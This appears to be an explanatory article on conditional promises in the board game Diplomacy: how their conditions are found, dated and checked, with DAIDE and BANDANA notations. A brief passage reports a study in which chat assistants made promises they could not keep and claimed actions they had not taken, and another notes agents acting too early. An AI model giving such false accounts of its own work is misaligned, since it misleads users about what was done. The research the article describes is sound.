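# Diplomacy promises that depend on other players' moves or on how the board turns out

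## How promises in Diplomacy come to depend on other players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), Russia or Turkey. Allan B. Calhamer designed it, and the current rulebook is Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). Players draw their powers at random, and chance plays no part after that. How a game goes depends on the agreements players make and whether they keep them.

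### The board and the year

The map divides Europe and its seas into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it controls. Russia starts with four units and every other power with three. A player who controls 18 centres wins. The game can also end if the surviving players agree to share a draw, or if the group stops at a fixed date or hour. All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a player without help makes slow progress against anyone who resists.

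A year of play has two turns, Spring and Fall. Each turn begins with negotiation, which lasts half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one. Players meet in twos and threes to bargain, threaten and spread rumours, and they sometimes write their agreements down. Each player then secretly writes an order for each unit. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and all the orders take effect together. Units driven out by a stronger attack must retreat or leave the board. After the Fall turn, players count their supply centres, and in Winter they build new units or remove surplus ones.

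A phase is a step in which all players write orders in secret and then resolve them together. It can be a movement, retreat or build phase. The rules forbid any talk before retreats and builds, so a player who wants to promise something about a Winter build has to do it during the Fall negotiation at the latest, before anyone knows how the Fall moves will turn out.

Language models play the same game in writing. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a project that puts a model in charge of each power, a model may send up to five messages in a negotiation phase, either privately to one power or to all of them, and then submits its orders in secret. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play full games this way, with several rounds of messages before each set of moves. This is convenient for researchers because the negotiations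 are preserved as text, while spoken ones usually are not.

### Orders and strength

A unit can do one of four things. It can hold, which means it stays where it is. A unit with no order or an illegal one also holds. It can move to a neighbouring province, which counts as an attack if the province is occupied. It can support another unit by staying in place and adding its strength to that unit's move or defence. If it is a fleet at sea, it can convoy an army from one coast to another. For example, a fleet in the North Sea can carry an English army from London to Norway.

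To resolve a conflict, the players count. A unit has a strength of 1, and every valid support adds 1. A unit can enter a contested province only if its strength is greater than that of whatever opposes it there; a tie is not enough. Three results come up constantly, and the rulebook has a small example of each:

- **Bounce:** a German army in Berlin and a Russian army in Warsaw both move to empty Silesia, 1 against 1, and both stay where they started.
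- **Cut support:** a German army in Silesia supports an attack on Warsaw, but a Russian army in Bohemia attacks Silesia, and the support no longer counts, although the Russian attack itself fails.
- **Dislodgement:** a French army moves from Marseilles into Burgundy with support from Gascony, 2 against 1, and the German army there must retreat or disband.

Support can make the result of one player's order depend on another player's. A player can support another player's unit as well as his own, but the support must match the order that the unit actually receives. If an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich into Silesia, and the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia, the support is wasted. A player also cannot refuse support for his unit. In one of the rulebook's examples, Austria orders armies from Serbia and Vienna into Budapest, intending them to bounce and keep the province empty. Russia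 supports the army from Serbia without being asked, so that army moves into Budapest.

The rulebook also prints the orders of a sample game, in which Turkey's two attacks on Rumania show how much one power's success can depend on another's orders. In Spring 1902, a Turkish army in Bulgaria attacks the Russian fleet in Rumania with support from the Black Sea. The attack fails because it has a strength of 2, while the fleet has two supports of its own and a strength of 3. Turkey repeats the attack in the Fall with Austria's help. Austria's army in Serbia supports the attack, and its army in Vienna attacks Galicia, which cuts the support that a Russian army there was giving to Rumania. A second Turkish army cuts Russia's other support by attacking Sevastopol. The attack now has a strength of 3 against 1, and Turkey dislodges the fleet. Without Austria's orders, it would have been 2 against 2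 and the attack would have failed again.

### Promises that bind nobody

Turkey therefore had good reason to want a promise from Austria, but promises have no force under the rules. Players may say what they like during negotiations, and their discussions and written agreements, in the words of Renegade Game Studios, "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". In one of the rulebook's examples, a Russian player lies to Germany, saying he will move his army out of Prussia, and then orders it to hold. Germany believes him and orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The army cannot enter Prussia, so it stays in Berlin, and the fleet has to stay in Kiel.

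Game theorists call this kind of communication "cheap talk", a term that Bachrach and Kramár (2022) apply to Diplomacy negotiations in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*. Players still have reason to keep their promises. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) accept lying as part of the game but warn that a player who lies all the time will run out of allies. Bachrach and Kramár, working at the AI company DeepMind, found that AI agents free to break agreements did much better than agents that always kept them. But when betrayed agents retaliated, even agents that had learned when breaking an agreement would benefit them kept more than 99.7% of their agreements.

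No rule in Diplomacy forbids breaking a promise, so no referee rules on whether a player has broken one. Researchers who want to measure betrayal have to compare players' messages with their orders. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, counts a commitment as broken when the action a player announced is missing from that player's final orders. Duffy and colleagues have a language model make a similar comparison. Checking a plain promise, such as "I will move to Sweden", means looking for that move in the orders, but a promise with an "if" in it also requires checking whether the condition was met.

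### Promises with an "if"

A conditional promise consists of an antecedent, which is the "if" part, and a consequent, which is what the player will do if the antecedent comes true. In "if you leave Burgundy, I will support your fleet into Belgium", leaving Burgundy is the antecedent and the support is the consequent. Phrases such as "as long as" or "provided that" can replace "if". The power that makes the promise is the promiser, the power that receives it is the promisee, and any other power is an outsider.

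How to judge a conditional promise depends a good deal on who can make its condition true. Sometimes the promiser can. Suppose Italy tells Austria, "If I decide to go south, I will keep out of Tyrolia." This gives Austria little security, because the decision is Italy's alone and Italy can escape the promise by deciding otherwise.

The promise about Burgundy works differently. Say that Germany makes it to France, which has an army there. The antecedent is now a price, and France chooses whether to pay it. Wongkamjan and colleagues print a real message of this type. Turkey, played by Cicero, had proposed an alliance, and the human player of Italy agreed to work with Turkey against Austria "as long as you don't build too many fleets". Turkey alone chooses what it builds, and no other power can oppose a build as it might oppose a move. How many fleets are too many is a separate difficulty. (The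 researchers give the exchange as a case of deception by Italy that their detector could not catch, because the agreement was about an alliance and named no particular move.)

Control by the promisee can be weaker than it looks, because players choose their orders but only partly control where their units end up. In another message from the same study, England tells Germany that it can take St. Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and offers support. Germany can order a fleet to Sweden, but a Russian fleet in the Gulf of Bothnia could move there too, and if neither had support, the two would bounce. Similarly, France can order its army out of Burgundy, but if the army bounces, it will still be there when the phase ends.

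Some promises depend on a move that neither party controls. Suppose Austria tells Turkey, "If Russia leaves Galicia this spring, I will support your army into Rumania in the fall." Galicia borders Austria's home provinces of Vienna and Budapest, so Austria may prefer to keep its own units for defence while a Russian army is there. Austria and Turkey can plead with Russia, threaten it or attack the army in Galicia, but only the Russian player can order that army to leave, and that player is not a party to the promise and may never have heard of it.

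The antecedent of a conditional promise is an outside condition when neither the promiser nor the promisee can settle alone whether it comes true, because it depends on an outsider's order or on how the orders resolve. "If my attack on Munich succeeds" is an outside condition even though the promiser orders the attack. In one of the rulebook's examples, an Austrian army in Bohemia, with support from Tyrolia, dislodges a German army from Munich as it tries to move to Silesia with support from Berlin. If Germany had ordered the army in Munich to hold and the army in Berlin to support it, the same Austrian attack would have failed because both sides would have had a strength of 2.

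The sample game shows how awkward an outside condition can become. The rulebook omits the players' negotiations, so we can imagine that Austria made Turkey the promise about Galicia just before Spring 1902. Russia had an army in Galicia and ordered it to Budapest. Austria's own army was leaving Budapest for Serbia, so the Russian army could have moved in if Austria had not also ordered armies to Budapest from Trieste and Vienna. All three bounced, and the Russian army stayed in Galicia.

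Russia's player ordered the army out of Galicia, but it never left because the armies of Austria, which had made the promise, blocked it. Austria did support the Turkish attack on Rumania in its Fall orders, so Turkey would have had no grounds for complaint. But if Austria had instead ordered its army in Serbia to hold, a researcher who looked only for the support order would find it missing and count a betrayal. A researcher who also considered the promise's condition might conclude that Austria owed Turkey nothing, or might object that Austria should not be excused by a failure it had caused.

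Before choosing between those verdicts, a researcher needs a way to check, from the messages and the record of play, whether an outside condition came true. The researcher must also decide whether the promiser is excused if it did not.

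## Spotting an outside condition and working out when it can be known

Researchers have to find a condition in the messages before they can check it, and players seldom state one as plainly as "if Russia leaves Galicia". Peskov and colleagues (2020) recorded human games of Diplomacy in which senders marked each message as truthful or a lie, and receivers marked whether they believed it. In one of these games, Italy's player talked at length with Germany, Austria, Russia and England, and those conversations contain most of the forms of condition that a researcher needs to recognise.

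### What outside conditions are about

Some outside conditions concern an outsider's order. In the recorded game, England wanted to move into Brest and offered to give up Denmark to Germany if Italy supported the move. Germany passed the terms on to Italy: "If you support Eng-Brest, England has agreed to vacate denmark for me." England is the promiser, Germany is the promisee and Italy is the outsider. Only Italy can order the support, but if it does and another power cuts that support, it is unclear whether Italy has "supported" England.

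Others concern where an outsider's units stand. England told Italy that moving an army to Wales "allows me to bounce in Lvp if France moves to IRI", meaning it could block Liverpool if a French fleet reached the Irish Sea. "Moves to" could mean France's order or the fleet's arrival, but England's plan only makes sense if it means the arrival, because the danger to Liverpool comes from a fleet in the Irish Sea. The two differ in the rulebook's sample game, where Russia ordered its army out of Galicia and the army bounced. The condition "if Russia orders its army out" would have been true there, even though the army was still in Galicia and "if Russia's army is gone" would have been false.

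A condition can also concern the result of an order by one of the two parties. "If my attack on Munich succeeds" is about the promiser's own order. Italy gave Austria a plan that depended on the promisee's order: "If the move to Gal does not work, and you don't get Sev". Austria could then move its army from Budapest to Trieste in the Fall, while an Austrian army from Serbia and Italy's army from Vienna bounced in Budapest to keep it free for a new unit.

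The second half of that condition, about Sevastopol, involves a supply centre. A centre changes owner only after a Fall turn, so an Austrian army could enter Sevastopol in Spring and Russia would still own it. Since Italy was planning for the Fall of the same year, "get" probably meant "occupy". Italy's proposal to England for dividing up France was about actual ownership: "if I'm way ahead on centers when France folds, you get more of France". This condition depends on how several powers play over several years, and the two players never settled what "way ahead" meant.

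| What the condition is about | Example | Who can make it false alone | When it can first be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's order | "If Italy orders support for my move to Brest" | The outsider | When players reveal their orders |
| An outsider's position | "If a French fleet reaches the Irish Sea" | The outsider | After the moves and any retreats |
| The result of the promiser's order | "If my attack on Munich succeeds" | The promiser | When the orders resolve |
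| The result of the promisee's order | "If you get into Galicia" | The promisee | When the orders resolve |
| Ownership of a supply centre | "If Russia loses Sevastopol this year" | Depends on who must take or defend it | After the Fall turn |

Not every condition about a supply centre is an outside condition. When Austria told Italy, "if you're not picking up Portugal, then I'll let Greece be", Italy could make the condition true by leaving Portugal alone.

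### Mixed control

The condition "if my attack on Munich succeeds" is met only if the promiser orders the attack and the attack is stronger than the defence. The promiser can order its own units to support the attack and ask other players for support, but outsiders can cut that support or add to the defence.

The promiser can therefore prevent the condition from being met, by never ordering the attack or by ordering it without the support it needs, but cannot guarantee that it will be met. The same is true of the promisee when the condition is about the promisee's order. For example, a promise of help "if you get into Galicia" gives Austria nothing if Austria never tries to get in.

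For this reason, a researcher should separate what one party controls in such a condition from what depends on everyone else. The condition "if my attack succeeds" is false both when the promiser never orders the attack and when three defenders repel it, but the first case gives more reason to doubt the promiser's good faith.

Conditions on an outsider can also involve mixed control, as when Austria's armies kept Russia's army in Galicia in the sample game.

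### Conditions without an "if"

A deal between Italy and Germany in the recorded game shows how easy it is to miss a condition. Germany wanted to enter Burgundy and asked Italy to leave Marseilles open so that the French army might go there. Italy replied, "If I leave Marseilles open, would you kindly use Burgundy in the Fall" to help take Marseilles, probably by attacking Gascony. Germany answered, "Will do."

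The stated condition was up to Italy, but the promise also had an unstated condition, which was that Germany's own order to move an army into Burgundy had to succeed. France might stop that move. Germany later wrote, "Sorry I won't be able to cut off Gascony this turn", adding that it should have supported its move from Munich to Burgundy instead of a different move. A researcher who wrote down only the stated condition might see that Italy had left Marseilles open, find no German attack on Gascony and count a betrayal.

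Other conditions are stated without the word "if". Germany had earlier promised to help Italy take Marseilles, but said, "I'll need to deal with Belgium first." *Should I Trust You?* does not list such phrases.

That 2025 paper describes a detector of lies in Diplomacy messages and sorts the lies by keywords such as "support", "trust" and "sorry", none of which marks a condition. But in one of its examples, Austria makes a conditional offer, "I'll support you into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria from Serbia". According to the caption, this is a lie because Austria never gave the support into Kiel. "In exchange for" makes the offer depend on the other player's support, so a researcher comparing messages with moves would also need to check whether that player ordered it.

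Three common expressions need particular care:

- **"Unless"** introduces the event that releases the promiser. In "I will stay out of Tyrolia unless France enters Piedmont", the antecedent is that France does *not* enter Piedmont. The promiser has not promised to enter Tyrolia if France does.
- **"As long as"** usually describes something that has to stay true. If Italy promises to leave Trieste alone as long as Russia stays out of Galicia, a researcher has to check Galicia in every phase that the promise covers.
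- **"Once"** suggests that the event will happen and leaves the date open. Austria proposed that Italy help against Turkey "once I've picked up some Russian dots", meaning supply centres. Such a promise can wait for years without being due.

The same words also appear in sentences that are not promises. Austria told Italy, "Unless Bohemia goes to Vienna, that guarantees a move to Galicia." This is a prediction about how the orders will resolve, so if it is wrong, Austria has miscalculated but has not broken a promise.

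Players leave many conditions unsaid because they seem obvious. Italy, unusually, stated one when discussing with England how to divide France, warning, "I may have to turn around and go east if Austria stabs me". Most players would want the same exception, but a researcher who adds every reasonable exception to every promise will never find a broken one. It seems safest to add an unstated condition only when the promised order would be impossible without it, as in Burgundy, or when the players mentioned it elsewhere in their negotiations.

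### Promises about an outsider

"If Russia leaves Galicia, I will support you" and "I'll get Russia out of Galicia" both depend on what Russia does. Russia's departure is the condition of the first promise, so if Russia stays, the promiser owes no support. In the second, the departure is what was promised, so if Russia stays, the promiser has failed to deliver it.

Players often promise only to try. Italy told England, "I'll try to get Germany on board", and a researcher can check this by looking for messages from Italy to Germany, regardless of what Germany did next. Some messages combine a promise about an outsider with a condition. Italy asked England to use its fleet in Denmark against the Baltic Sea "if I make sure Germany does not retake Den". England's help would depend on whether Italy restrained Germany, whose moves Italy could try to influence but could not control.

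Research on chat assistants makes a similar distinction. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises of later action that an assistant has no means of carrying out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a program that runs only when the user writes. It uses the term "agentive failure" for cases where a third party would have to act and the assistant cannot delegate the task, as in "A colleague will call you back". The paper's detector records who is supposed to perform the promised act separately from what is supposed to trigger it. The promises about Galicia differ in the same way, since Russia's move triggers one and Russia would have to perform the other.

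Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder or a call from a member of staff. They gave these to four open-weight models in five setups: no tools, basic tools, and basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. They also varied whether the model played a general assistant or a customer-support agent, and whether the prompt stated what the assistant could do after its reply. This produced 23,440 responses.

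With no tools and no such statement, 45.9% of the general assistants' responses failed. In 37.2% of responses the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it had not done. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, although it also judged its own answers. The judging program tended to find too many failures. After correcting for its false alarms, the researchers still estimated a rate of at least 31.5% for the four smaller models.

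Agentive failures were rare among the general assistants, so this study gives little reason to think that models often promise other people's actions. The result may have little bearing on Diplomacy, though, where persuading other powers is a large part of the game. Unlike an assistant with no way to contact anyone, a Diplomacy player can write to Russia. Promising "I'll get Russia out of Galicia" may be rash, but the player can try to make it happen.

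### When the players can know

After finding a condition, the researcher works out when the promiser could have known whether it was true. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of AI agents in group chats, a connected software service posts a message that makes each condition true, which gives the agent a clear signal to act on. Diplomacy players get no such signal while writing their orders, so they can't see what Russia does and then respond in the same phase.

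Suppose Austria tells Turkey during the Spring negotiation, "If Russia leaves Galicia, I will support you into Rumania." Austria has not said when it will give the support.

The promise may be about the next movement phase. Russia moves in Spring, everyone sees the result, and Austria supports Turkey in the Fall if Galicia is clear. Austria then knows whether the condition is met before it writes its Fall orders. Players sometimes make this order explicit with "then", as in another message from *Should I Trust You?*: "If you vacate Serbia I would be happy to then move my units back".

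When the wording of a promise doesn't make clear when its condition can be known, the map can help. Italy offered Austria the use of a fleet in the Eastern Mediterranean, writing "If your move to Armenia works (likely), you may want to use my fleet" for a bounce in Constantinople. The Eastern Mediterranean does not border Constantinople, so the fleet would first have to move to the Aegean. The bounce could therefore only happen in a later phase, when both players would know whether Austria had reached Armenia.

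Austria may instead mean the current phase, in which case it is promising to order the support if it expects Russia to leave. England's offer to give up Denmark was probably this kind of promise. Italy's support, England's move to Brest and Germany's return to Denmark were all part of the same set of orders, so England had to decide whether to trust Italy before it could see Italy's order. Italy had just said "fat chance" to the idea of helping England, but then told Germany that it would give the support. By the next turn, Germany had Denmark back and England had a fleet in Brest.

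A forecast can go wrong in two ways. Austria may order the support and find that Russia stayed, or withhold it and find that Russia left. In the second case, the condition was met and Austria didn't give the promised order, but it may have had good reason to expect Russia to stay. Whether or not that excuses Austria, the researcher can look for evidence of what it believed. After negotiation, Duffy and colleagues' software prompts each model to state its intentions for the current phase, including the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. An answer such as "Russia will stay, so I will not support Turkey" would show that the model was relying on a forecast.

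Players can avoid some of this uncertainty by making a promise depend on an outsider's word. In an earlier negotiation, Germany told Italy that "England agreed to it on the condition that you would confirm that move". Italy could confirm the move in a message before anyone submitted orders. England would then know that its condition was met, but not whether Italy was telling the truth.

A promise may also concern the retreat or build that follows the moves. Germany might say, "If France drives my army out of Burgundy, I will retreat to Munich." It will know whether that has happened before it has to write the retreat. In the recorded game, Italy asked to "borrow" Trieste from Austria and promised, "I'll place another fleet with it." Italy would know after the Fall turn whether it had gained a build, and could then choose a fleet.

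Researchers who use a language model to find promises can also have it record each promise's timing. The prompt in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of deals in a conquest game, has labels for "this turn", "next turn", "when possible" and "unspecified". The model is instructed to use a more specific label than "unspecified" when the transcript strongly implies one. A conditional promise in Diplomacy needs two labels, one for the phase that settles the condition and one for the phase in which the promiser is supposed to act. If the two phases are the same, the promiser had to act on a forecast of whether the condition would be met.

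### Conditional orders by e-mail

People who played Diplomacy by e-mail could write some of these conditions into their orders. In the late 1980s, Ken Lowe wrote the first version of the Judge, a program that receives players' orders by e-mail and resolves them. *The Diplomacy Judge User's Manual* (Blau, 2004) explains that players could attach "if", "then" and "else" to orders for a future phase. The program did not accept conditions on orders for the current phase. A player could therefore make a Fall order depend on the result of the Spring moves, but could not make a Spring order depend on another player's Spring order.

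The program could test only whether a unit stood in a given province at the beginning of the named phase. The player could specify the unit's owner and whether it was an army or a fleet, or leave either open. An older help file, *Syntax for Orders* (1991), gives a full example for a player with units in Kiel and Munich, evidently Germany. The orders are for the Fall 1905 movement phase and apply only if there is no French army in the Ruhr and there is a Russian unit in Prussia or Silesia.

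If both parts are true, the unit in Kiel moves to Berlin with support from Munich. Berlin borders both Prussia and Silesia, so this would put a unit in the way of a Russian advance. Otherwise, Kiel moves to the Ruhr with support from Munich. If the Ruhr is empty, Germany occupies it. If a French army is there, Germany attacks it with a strength of 2, even if Russia is also threatening Berlin.

The brackets around "Prussia or Silesia" matter because the program read "and" and "or" from left to right. Without them, a Russian army in Silesia would have been enough to send Kiel to Berlin, even with a French army in the Ruhr. Players write to one another in ordinary English, without such brackets, so a promise whose condition contains both "and" and "or" can be ambiguous.

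The program's test suits conditions about an outsider's position. It can also replace some conditions about results. For example, instead of "if my attack on Munich succeeds", Austria could test for an Austrian army in Munich at the start of the next phase. But the test cannot distinguish a Russian army that tried to leave Galicia and bounced from one that never tried to leave. It also cannot show who owns a supply centre, because a power keeps a centre after its unit leaves, until another power takes it.

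Players could handle uncertainty about ownership differently for builds. If a player sent more build orders than they could use, the program gave priority to the later ones. Blau therefore advises players to list future builds from least to most preferred, in case they gain fewer centres than they expect.

None of this made a promise binding, because a player could delete stored orders with a "clear" command before the phase arrived. The program also could not hold a message until a condition came true, so a player who wanted to tell an ally "Russia has left, and my support is coming" had to wait for the results before writing.

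## Stating the condition so that it can be checked

Before the Spring 1902 moves, Austria tells Italy, "If Russia leaves Galicia this spring, I will move Trieste to Albania in the fall." Austria has an army in Trieste and Russia has one in Galicia. The promised move is easy to check, because Austria's Fall orders either include it or they don't. The condition is harder, because "leaves Galicia" could mean at least four things:

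- Russia orders its army out of Galicia.
- The army gets out, willingly or not, and is no longer there after the moves and retreats.
- No Russian unit is in Galicia after the moves and retreats.
- Galicia is empty after the moves and retreats.

### Four readings and four events

Here are four things that could happen to the Russian army that spring:

- It moves to Ukraine, and nobody else enters Galicia.
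- It tries to move to Rumania, where a Turkish army is holding. It bounces, 1 against 1, and stays in Galicia.
- Russia orders it to hold, but an Austrian army from Vienna, with support from Budapest, dislodges it. It retreats to Ukraine, and the Austrian army now occupies Galicia.
- It moves to Ukraine, and a second Russian army moves into Galicia from Warsaw.

| What happens | Did Russia order its army out? | Did that army get out? | Is Galicia free of Russian units? | Is Galicia empty? |
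|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful move to Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bounced move to Rumania | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dislodgement by Austria | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement from Warsaw | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The readings give the same result only when the move to Ukraine succeeds. In every other case, whether Austria owes Italy the move to Albania depends on what "leaves" means.

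Italy's and Austria's motives help in choosing between the readings. Italy evidently wants the Austrian army further away, because Trieste borders Venice, one of Italy's home supply centres, and Albania does not. Austria wants to wait because an army in Trieste can move to Vienna or Budapest if the Russians threaten them, while an army in Albania can reach neither in one move.

The reading "no Russian unit is in Galicia" serves Italy's purpose best, because Austria must then move its army out of Trieste as soon as it no longer has a reason to keep it there. If Galicia had to be empty, Austria could drive the Russians out, occupy the province itself and keep its army beside Venice. Italy could hardly have thought that Austria was offering to send its army away while the Russians were still next to Vienna. This counts against a reading that Italy might prefer, on which Russia only has to order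 its army out and Austria must move even if the Russian army bounces. It also counts against treating the condition as met when a second Russian army has replaced the first.

Even this reading doesn't fit Austria's purpose perfectly. The Russian army could leave Galicia by capturing Budapest, and Austria would then need the army in Trieste even more. If nobody else entered Galicia, all four readings would still count the condition as met. Austria could have said "if Russia leaves Galicia and stays out of my home centres", but a researcher can note the problem without adding those words to the promise.

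### A language with an "if"

A player writing in English can leave all this open, but programs that negotiate in a formal language have to be more definite. The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE, 2010) specifies such a language. Each program plays a power and connects to a server that runs the game and passes on messages. The messages consist mostly of three-letter tokens, such as RUS for Russia, GAL for Galicia and AMY for an army.

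Each level of the language includes all the lower ones. Programs can propose peace and alliances at level 10, particular orders at level 20, and a division of provinces and supply centres at level 40. They can name a future turn only at level 90 and state a condition only at level 100, so Austria could not make its promise to Italy in a game set to level 40.

A conditional message begins with IFF and a condition, followed by THN and the message that applies if the condition is met. The sender can add ELS and another message that applies otherwise. The specification gives one full example, evidently from England to Russia:

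| Tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `IFF` | If |
| `NOT` | it is not true that |
| `XDO ((RUS FLT (STP NCS)) BLD)` | Russia orders a new fleet on the north coast of St. Petersburg, |
| `THN` | then |
| `PRP` | England proposes |
| `FOR (SPR 1902)` | for the Spring 1902 moves |
| `XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (RUS FLT GOB) MTO SWE)` | that its fleet in Norway support the Russian fleet in the Gulf of Bothnia into Sweden; |
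| `ELS` | otherwise |
| `INS` | England insists |
| `FOR (SPR 1902)` | for the same moves |
| `XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT DEN) MTO SWE)` | that its fleet in Norway support the German fleet in Denmark into Sweden. |

A Russian fleet on that coast could attack Norway, so England is offering to help Russia if Russia does not build one and threatening to help Germany if it does.

XDO means that a power gives a certain order. Without a date, it refers to the next turn in which that kind of order is possible, so a build order refers to the coming winter and a support order refers to the next movement phase. If England sent this message during the Fall 1901 negotiation without dating the support, it would be promising support in Fall 1901, before Russia had built anything. FOR moves the support to Spring 1902.

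An arrangement proposed with PRP takes effect only if every power that receives it answers YES, so an unanswered PRP is only an offer. INS is more like a demand, but when it concerns the sender's own units, the receiver should expect the sender to go ahead regardless of the reply.

England's condition depends on the receiver, because Russia receives the message and decides what Russia builds. If England sent the same message to Germany, it would be an outside condition. England should then also swap the two halves, since the specification recommends wording a conditional so that the receiver prefers the THN part. The ELS part is often a threat, as it is here.

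### What a condition can contain

In DAIDE, a condition has the same form as an "arrangement", which is anything that powers could propose to one another. The most useful forms for outside conditions are:

- **XDO**, for an order. If the condition is that Italy orders a certain support, it is met even if another power cuts that support.
- **OCC**, for a unit's position. `OCC (RUS UNT GAL)` means that a Russian unit of either type occupies Galicia.
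- **SCD**, for the ownership of supply centres. `SCD (RUS SEV)` means that Russia has Sevastopol.

OCC and SCD describe long-term plans, so a condition that uses either of them needs a date. Otherwise it could come true years later.

Austria could write its promise to Italy as follows:

`IFF (FOR (SPR 1902) (NOT (OCC (RUS UNT GAL)))) THN (PRP (FOR (FAL 1902) (XDO ((AUS AMY TRI) MTO ALB))))`

This uses the reading that no Russian unit is in Galicia. The first date could still confuse someone, because the Russian army is in Galicia before the Spring moves. Austria must mean the position after those moves.

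The other readings are harder to express. XDO needs a specific order, so "Russia orders its army out" becomes a list of seven possible moves, one to each province that borders Galicia, joined by ORR, which means "or". For "Galicia is empty", Austria would have to rule out a unit from each of the seven powers. "That army gets out" is the most awkward, because DAIDE identifies a unit only by its owner, type and province. If one Russian army leaves Galicia and another arrives from Warsaw, the new army has the same description as the old one, `RUS AMY GAL`.

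A demilitarised zone, or DMZ, is an agreement that certain powers will keep out of certain provinces. Austria could write its condition as `DMZ (RUS) (GAL)`, but this would require more than the absence of Russian units from Galicia, because a power that accepts a DMZ must also not order any unit into the province or support one into it. If Russia left Galicia and another Russian army then tried to enter and bounced, the province would be free of Russians but Russia would not have respected the zone.

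The order of tokens can also change a condition that covers several turns. FOR outside NOT means that something is true in none of the turns, while NOT outside FOR means only that it is untrue in at least one. If Italy promises to leave Trieste alone "as long as Russia stays out of Galicia this year", it needs FOR outside NOT. With NOT outside FOR, Russia could occupy Galicia all summer and still satisfy the condition by leaving in the fall.

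### Conditions about success

A power cannot use "bounced" or "succeeded" in a condition because DAIDE reserves its result codes for the server's reports. To express "if my attack on Munich succeeds", Austria has to restate the result as a later position, as in conditional orders sent to the Judge. For example, `FOR (SPR 1902) (OCC (AUS UNT MUN))` means that an Austrian unit is in Munich after the Spring moves.

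This is usually what the players care about, but it is not quite the same condition, because it would also be true if the German army left Munich and an Austrian army moved in unopposed. If that difference mattered, Austria could add to the condition that Germany orders its army in Munich to hold.

Some conditions about results cannot be restated as conditions about where units end up. Suppose England promises something "if nobody cuts my support for your move to Brest". If Brest is empty and undefended, the army gets in whether or not another power cuts the support, so the final positions don't show whether the condition was met. An annotator should keep it as a condition about a result and check it against the report of the orders.

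Some conditions are vague even in a formal language. A player could use DAIDE's term for peace, PCE, to make a promise conditional on peace between Russia and Italy, but DAIDE defines peace only vaguely. *Coding Press* (2013), a set of programming notes on the Diplomacy program Albert, describes a checkable test. Albert treats peace as broken when the other power moves or retreats into a province containing one of Albert's units or supply centres, or supports another unit into one. It also reacts to moves into certain neighbouring provinces, such as Wales when Albert plays England. An annotator could use a similar test for "if Russia attacks you".

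The notes list the tokens that Albert can interpret, and neither IFF nor FOR is among them. Albert could agree to an order, and it counted a breach when the other power did not do what it had promised. But it could not agree that the order was binding only if Russia left Galicia.

### BANDANA's order commitments

BANDANA, another framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate, has a simpler language. Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, describes its deals while presenting a program for a 2017 negotiation competition. The basic unit is an order commitment:

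oc = (y, φ, o)

Here *y* is the year, φ is either Spring or Fall, and *o* is the order. The order names a unit, and the power that owns the unit has to give the order. Austria's move would be (1902, Fall, army in Trieste to Albania). A demilitarised zone has a year, a phase, a list of powers and a list of provinces. A deal is a list of order commitments and a list of demilitarised zones, and the powers involved accept or reject the deal.

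None of these has a place for a condition. This hardly matters for a simple exchange. One deal can include both France's order to leave Burgundy and Germany's order to support a French fleet into Belgium. The competition did not allow programs to break deals, and the module that chose each program's orders always followed its deals, so neither side needed a condition to protect itself.

An outside condition is different because Austria and Italy cannot put a Russian order in their deal unless Russia joins it. Even then, Russia would only have committed its army to trying to leave Galicia. Austria could wait until Galicia was clear and then offer Italy an unconditional deal for the Fall. But Italy would have no commitment to rely on when it wrote its Spring orders, when it might have to decide whether to guard Venice.

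BANDANA's tuple is still a good way to record the second half of a promise, because the annotator has to write down an exact order and the phase in which the promiser has to give it. The first half, the condition, needs to be recorded just as exactly.

### A record for annotators

Computer scientists who study cooperation between programs have long used a notation that includes both the condition and the promised action. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* uses the same four parts for promises made by AI assistants.

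These parts don't include dates. As *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out, a conditional commitment does not by itself set the order of its two halves, and the consequent can come about even if the antecedent never does. Austria might move its army from Trieste to Albania in Spring, before anyone knows what Russia has done. It could not then give the promised order in Fall, and an annotator who looked only for that order would record a broken promise, even though Italy had already got what it wanted.

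AI assistants sometimes act early as well. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, the assistant had promised to do something, such as book a room, once a condition was met. When no policy stated who could cancel a request, the six models acted too soon in 0% to 10% of runs.

The commitment language Cupid handles timing with deadlines. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a merchant who quotes a price to a customer. The quote commits the merchant to ship the goods within five units of time after payment, if the customer pays within ten units. The commitment expires if the customer does not pay in time, and the merchant violates it if the customer does but the goods are not shipped in time.

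Austria's promise can follow the same course. If Galicia is free of Russian units after Spring, the promise is due. Austria then owes Italy the move, and only then can it break the promise. If a Russian unit is still there, the promise has lapsed and Austria never owed Italy the move.

The following record has a date for each half of the promise and room for the readings that the annotator did not choose:

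| Field | Entry for the Galicia promise |
|---|---|
| Promiser | Austria |
| Promisee | Italy |
| Antecedent | No Russian unit is in Galicia |
| Date of test | After the Spring 1902 moves and any retreats |
| Who controls it | Mainly Russia, which can order its army to leave or stay; any power with units nearby, including Austria, can block the army or help to drive it out |
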